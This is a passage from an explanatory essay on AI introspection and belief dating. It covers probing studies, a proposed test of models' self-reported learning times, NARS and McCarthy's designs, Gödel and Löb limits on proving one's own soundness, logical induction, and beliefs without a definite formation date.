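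A model could have learned to do this from the questions alone. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". It used the model's basic representations of those names, before any layer had processed them in context. It did at least as well as the models:

| Belief to label | Model's own labels | Classifier with two names |
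|---|---|---|
| Llama, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier may have picked up something as simple as how common each name is, since models hold facts about well-known subjects more firmly.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They injected the pattern for the prompt's answer while leaving the text unchanged, and Gemma then labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases instead of 17%. They took this as evidence that the model was reading its own state. But a model that only estimated dominance from the names would also respond to a stronger representation of one name. The study therefore supports the claim that models have belief-like states that guide their answers, but it does not yet show that models can observe those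 states.

Belief dominance also concerns only beliefs that form while the model answers, so it can't show when the model learned that Paris is the capital. It could perhaps show at which word of its reasoning a model switched from Paris to New York, although the researchers averaged over the whole text.

### A test for reported dates

None of these studies asks a model when it formed a belief and checks the answer against a near-identical outsider. Researchers could do so by combining their methods:

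1. Invent several hundred facts, such as "the Velden bridge has nine arches", and assign each one at random to an early or a late stage of training.
2. Train a model on the early facts and then on the late ones, and log the order.
3. Teach the model to answer "Did you learn this early or late?" using some of the facts.
4. Ask the same question about 100 other facts, 50 from each stage.
5. Give the 100 questions to an outside model that started out identical and had the same lessons in step 3, but never trained on the facts in step 2.

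The outside model can use only the text of the questions. It should be as similar as possible to the first model, because otherwise a difference in their scores might reflect only a difference in ability. The researchers should also keep the facts private and have someone else check the results, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for cognitive tests in general.

Suppose the model dates 80 of the 100 facts correctly, well above the 50 it would get by guessing. The result still means little if the outside model gets 78. With 100 questions, chance alone can easily move each score by up to 8 points, so a gap of 2 is no evidence of a real difference. Even if thousands more questions confirmed the gap, a system that had never learned the facts could achieve almost all of the model's success.

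The outside model's score of 78 shows that the text contained clues to the dates, so the test can't establish whether the first model relied on the text. Perhaps most of the early facts were about bridges and most of the late ones about rivers. The researchers should then reassign the facts at random and start again. If the outside model now scores 50 and the first model still scores 80, the gap of 30 points is far too large to be chance, and the first model must be using something it retained from training.

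Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model named the right stage for 79.8% of unfamiliar test names. It probably meets this standard, because an outsider couldn't infer the stage from random strings such as "sjdhf". But a correct answer could reflect how recently a name appeared in training rather than when it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers need to repeat the test after training the model again on some of the early facts.

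Suppose they retrain the model on half of the 50 early test facts and leave the other half alone. The second group is needed because any further training might shift all the answers. Here are two possible results:

| Early facts that the model calls "early" | Before | After, if it reports first learning | After, if it reports latest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 facts shown again | 20 | 20 | 5 |
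| 25 facts not shown again | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the last column, the model has the same problem as a NARS belief whose creation time changes at every revision. This result is the more likely one, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' measurements of activations showed that retraining moved a group of names to the recent end of the line. If it occurs, the researchers could include some retrained facts in the lessons in step 3, with "early" as the correct answer. If the model still couldn't date other retrained facts, it would probably have kept too little information about when it first learned them.

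Researchers could test whether the date a model reports for a belief depends on an internal signal by moving its activations along the direction that separates facts learned early from facts learned late. The reported dates should shift earlier or later to match. An equally large change in a random direction shouldn't have this effect, nor should adding a sentence to the prompt such as "people have known this for years". If that sentence shifts the dates just as much, the model may be judging how old a fact sounds.

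The equivalent test is simpler for an agent that stores its beliefs with dates. The developer changes a belief's stored formation time from 2 March to 9 March, leaves everything else alone, and asks the agent when it formed the belief. An agent that reads its records should now say 9 March. That answer would match the record but be false, so the developer also needs a separate log to check whether the original dates in the store were right.

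## Limits that better records do not remove

A complete and accurate log would settle most, but not all, questions about when a system formed a belief. More memory or a different design would ease the practical limits that remain, but other limits apply to any system that reasons about itself, however much it records.

### Records of records

Recording a thought is also an event inside the system. If the storeroom robot had to record everything that happened in its mind, it would also have to record the making of each record, and so on without end.

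Suppose the robot has one new thought in each working cycle. In the next cycle, it records every event from the previous one, including the writing of other records. It writes one record in cycle 2, two in cycle 3 and n − 1 in cycle n, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 records after n cycles. The table compares this robot with one that records only its thoughts and one that stops at five levels (records of thoughts, records of those records, and so on).

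| Cycles | One level | Five levels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 35 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | 485 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 4,985 | 499,500 |

In cycle 1,000, the robot with no limit writes 999 records and has one new thought. Full copies of memory would be even worse. If each copy included all the earlier ones, memory would double every time, and 20 copies would make it about a million times larger.

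The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in 1949 against the idea that people know their own minds directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that grasping one mental state takes a second state, grasping the second takes a third, and so on, unless some state could grasp itself, which he thought impossible. The regress is a problem only if a system must know about every state it is in. McCarthy saw little use in a robot knowing that it is aware that it is aware. He expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be more useful, and they don't require a long chain of awareness.

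Designers have three ways to stop the series, each with a cost:

- **A single level:** NARS keeps records of its thoughts in the same memory as everything else, and records with low priority drop out. But when a new task enters a concept, NARS temporarily raises that concept's priority. A record that mentions the storeroom can therefore make the robot think about the storeroom more, so recording changes what it records. A log outside the reasoner avoids this, but the robot can't use the log in its reasoning without reading it back in.
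- **A fixed number of levels:** The cost then grows only in proportion to the number of thoughts, but nothing monitors the top level.
- **Monitors that watch each other:** With two monitors, as in Kennedy and Sloman's design, neither goes unwatched. But if each recorded everything the other wrote, a single thought would start an endless exchange, so they also need a rule about what to ignore. A bug that both monitors share could still escape them.

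No system can have a complete record of itself up to the present, because it has not yet recorded its latest act of recording. This is a limit in principle, but it would hardly matter to the storeroom's manager, who needs only a record of the original conclusion. How many thoughts a system records is a practical choice.

### What NARS can't see in itself

Wang and colleagues write that NARS is aware of only "the tip of an iceberg" of its reasoning. The rest follows the same logic but falls outside the system's limited attention. *Self-awareness and self-control*, a section of the online text *A General Theory of Intelligence*, adds that such a system can't fully specify what each of its operations requires and causes. It therefore can't always predict its own behaviour or explain its past actions. This limit is practical, since a faster machine with more memory could notice more. It still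 could never notice everything, because noticing uses the same time and memory as the rest of its thinking.

NARS also has a core that experience can't change, including the grammar of its language, its inference rules, its basic routines for memory and control, and its set of mental operations. Suppose the constant k, which sets how quickly confidence grows, is part of the storeroom robot's code and equals 1. If someone typed in "my k is 3", the robot could store this as a belief and repeat it when asked, while its code still used k = 1. Changing either the belief or the code would leave the other unchanged.

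A designer could fix this particular problem with an operation that reads k from the code, much as the "feel" operation reads the system's satisfaction. But Wang and colleagues want the core to stay fixed. They object to proposals for systems that rewrite themselves completely, because such a system would have to be sure that each change was an improvement and have the resources to deliberate about it.

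Wang and colleagues argue that if a NARS could watch itself run in machine language, it would have two descriptions of the same process, with no exact translation between them. The robot might have a list of every instruction it executed at clock time 50 and still have to work out which ones amounted to accepting a belief.

### Definite facts or uncertain evidence?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a system's knowledge of itself is incomplete, uncertain and often inconsistent, like its knowledge of the outside world. They contrast this view with McCarthy's programme. McCarthy (1995) counted a robot's information as conscious if the robot could learn about it by observing it. In another version of the same abstract, McCarthy treated a program's consciousness of self as having "certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind".

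The case for McCarthy's approach is that a computer's memory has a definite state, which its program can read. If a robot's log contains a conclusion dated 50, the robot gains nothing by treating the entry's presence as a matter of degree. Exact facts like this are also useful for control. McCarthy describes a reasoning program that monitors the intermediate results of a separate theorem prover. The program can count the redundant results without guessing, and if there are too many, it restarts the prover with different settings.

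The case for Wang's approach is that many questions about a mind have no stored answer. McCarthy wanted a theorem prover called SNARK to be able to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. SNARK could count the lemmas exactly, but to support the claim that they caused the slowness, it would have to compare runs with and without the repetition. Similarly, in the run with the wolf, NARS was much more certain that it was satisfied than of the reason.

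The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because McCarthy also expected most of a robot's important beliefs to be uncertain. They suit different questions. The storeroom robot should treat "my log contains this conclusion, dated 50" as a fact, and "I drew it because of the check at 50" as a judgment with a confidence level. "I had no earlier conclusion" is also a judgment, since the log may have gaps.

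### Why a reasoner can't prove that it is sound

Mathematical limits prevent a robot from establishing some facts about its own mind. McCarthy gives the example of a telephone number. A robot can show that it knows the number by finding it in memory or deriving it. To show that it doesn't know the number and couldn't work it out, the robot has to prove that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so this proof would also show that its beliefs are consistent.

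Kurt Gödel ruled out such a proof in 1931. He showed that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. McCarthy gets around this by having the robot prove a weaker statement, that if its beliefs are consistent, then the number doesn't follow from them. This gives the robot enough reason to look the number up.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result about soundness. A reasoner is sound if everything it proves is true. To vouch for its own soundness, the robot would need to prove "if I can prove p, then p is true" for every statement p. Löb showed that a theory like Gödel's can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

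To see why, suppose the robot has no evidence about whether the storeroom is locked, but can prove "if I can prove that the storeroom is locked, then it is locked". Let L be the sentence "If I can prove this sentence, then the storeroom is locked". L refers to itself, like the sentences on the whiteboard.

1. If the robot can prove L, it can also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results it can prove that the storeroom is locked. The robot can follow this argument, so it proves "if I can prove L, I can prove that the storeroom is locked".
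2. It trusts its proofs about the storeroom, so it concludes "if I can prove L, the storeroom is locked".
3. That conclusion is L itself, so the robot has proved L.
4. It can now prove that it can prove L. By step 2, the storeroom is locked.

The robot has "proved" that the storeroom is locked without checking the door. If it trusted all its proofs in this way, it could use the same steps to prove that the storeroom is unlocked, or that 0 = 1. A consistent robot therefore can't prove its own soundness. Gödel's result is the special case in which p is "0 = 1".

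If a designer gave the robot an extra axiom that its old theory is sound, the robot would have a new, stronger theory whose soundness it couldn't prove, just as each new monitor needs another monitor to watch it. Better records wouldn't help. The robot can still prove particular statements and look up its past conclusions, but it can't prove that all the conclusions it will ever reach are true.

### Learning one's own probabilities

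A reasoner that uses probabilities can get closer to an accurate account of its own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities on each "day", a numbered step of its calculation. A separate process slowly supplies proved theorems, and the reasoner has to find good probabilities before the proofs arrive. For example, if it has no efficient way to predict a distant digit of π, it learns to assign about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7.

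Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as market prices. If a sentence has a probability of 0.7, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A program is efficient if the time it takes to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

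The algorithm meets this condition by combining more and more traders into a single firm. On day n it sets prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm's total gain never exceeds $1.

The reasoner computes its probabilities, so the formal language can describe them. Suppose the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.8 today but gives only 0.5 to the sentence "today's probability of φ is between 0.7 and 0.9". A trader can buy this sentence for 50 cents and collect $1 once the theorem process verifies the calculation. If the reasoner kept making such mistakes, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so the mistakes must eventually stop.

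The introspection theorem makes this precise. It requires a theory that can represent any computable function, along with the following:

- a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out
- lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ for each day, which an efficient method can calculate and which may depend on the reasoner's own probabilities
- a positive margin δₙ that an efficient program can calculate and that shrinks towards zero.

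Write Pₙ(φₙ) for the probability that the reasoner gives φₙ on day n. Then there is a positive error εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day n:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the reasoner gives the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, the reasoner gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

With bounds of 0.7 and 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the results look like this:

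| Actual probability of φₙ | Probability of "it is between 0.7 and 0.9" |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Above 1 − εₙ |
| 0.705 | No guarantee |
| 0.60 | Below εₙ |

The gap around each bound allows for self-referential sentences. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which each sentence states that its own probability on day n is below 50%. The reasoner's probabilities for these sentences get extremely close to 50%, and no efficient method can determine whether they are above or below it.

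The theorem covers every day, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner is right on any particular day, because the error εₙ only has to shrink eventually. If εₙ is greater than 1 for the first million days, the two conditions rule out nothing during that time. The trading argument has the same gap, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of mistakes. One could replace the first million days of probabilities with random numbers and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues write that for any particular sentence and day, it is "hard to say" whether the reasoner will get its own probability right.

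There is also no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor takes to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for provable sentences. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any level of probability below certainty, and name a day after which the sentence's probability would stay above that level. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking, for every level, whether its probability was at or below that level after the named day. This would always settle whether the sentence was provable, which no program can do.

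Gödel's theorem also limits the reasoner. If it reasons from the standard axioms of arithmetic, it learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can calculate. But its probability that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, never settles at 0 or 1. It does learn a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem forbids. Roughly, it assigns a statement φ a probability of at least 95%, given that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely. This also holds only in the long run, and it needs careful wording to exclude self-referential sentences.

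Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. The algorithm shows that a program can come to know its own current probabilities without contradiction. To report what it believed on day 50, the program would still need a saved copy of those probabilities or enough time to recalculate them.

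### Beliefs without a formation date

Even a complete log can't supply a date that never existed. Suppose the storeroom door squeaks once a day, and each squeak adds 0.02 units of evidence that the hinge is wearing out. With k = 1, the robot's expectation starts at 0.5 and creeps upwards:

| Threshold for belief | Day the robot reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 75 |

The expectation rises only from 0.7475 to 0.75 between day 49 and day 50. If the robot orders a repair at 0.75, it became ready to act on day 50 and can say so. But if no threshold affects what the robot does, "I have believed this since day 50" is false, because it implies that the robot changed its mind that day. More detailed records would only show the same smooth rise in smaller steps.

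The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that people can't always know their own sensations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, someone feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up until noon. At one point she is barely cold and correctly believes that she feels cold. A moment later she is slightly warmer and the same belief may be false, so Williamson thinks the earlier belief was too close to error to count as knowledge. Keith DeRose replied that this doesn't affect clear cases, since someone who is very cold can know it. The robot can also use clear cases in its answer by saying, "I didn't believe this on day 10, I did by day 75, and I gradually became surer in between."

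A belief that is only implied by other beliefs may also have no formation date. Suppose the robot learned on day 3 that the storeroom has only one door, and on day 9 that this door has an alarm. On day 20 the manager asks whether every door to the storeroom has an alarm, and the robot, which had never considered the question, says yes. McCarthy suggests the word "subaware" for a similar case, in which a fact is outside a robot's consciousness but would enter it if the robot considered an action that depended on that fact.

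The robot had the evidence before it had the belief, as with the general conclusion that it drew only when the manager asked at 85. It should report both dates: "I concluded this on day 20, from facts I have known since day 9." If other facts, learned on days 2 and 7, had also implied the answer, the robot should give day 7 instead of day 9. Each set of premises is complete only when the robot learns the last one, and the robot should use the date of the set completed first.

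Wang and colleagues let a designer give NARS some beliefs before it has any experience. The robot should describe these as built in, because giving a date would suggest that it had learned them.

The meaning of a belief can also change while its wording stays the same. In NARS, a term's meaning depends on its relations to other terms, which change with experience. Suppose the robot knows only about key locks and later learns about electronic ones. "The storeroom is locked" then no longer means quite what it meant at clock time 10. If the change matters to the manager, the robot should say when it first accepted the sentence and how its understanding of "locked" has changed since.

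The records have to allow for such answers. If every belief must have exactly one formation date, the program has to enter something, and the record time is the easiest choice. The field should accept a range of dates and have separate entries for "unknown" and "no single date". If the robot has lost the log entry for a conclusion, it should say that it doesn't know when it reached that conclusion. That answer would be wrong for the hinge, because it suggests that a better record would contain the date.
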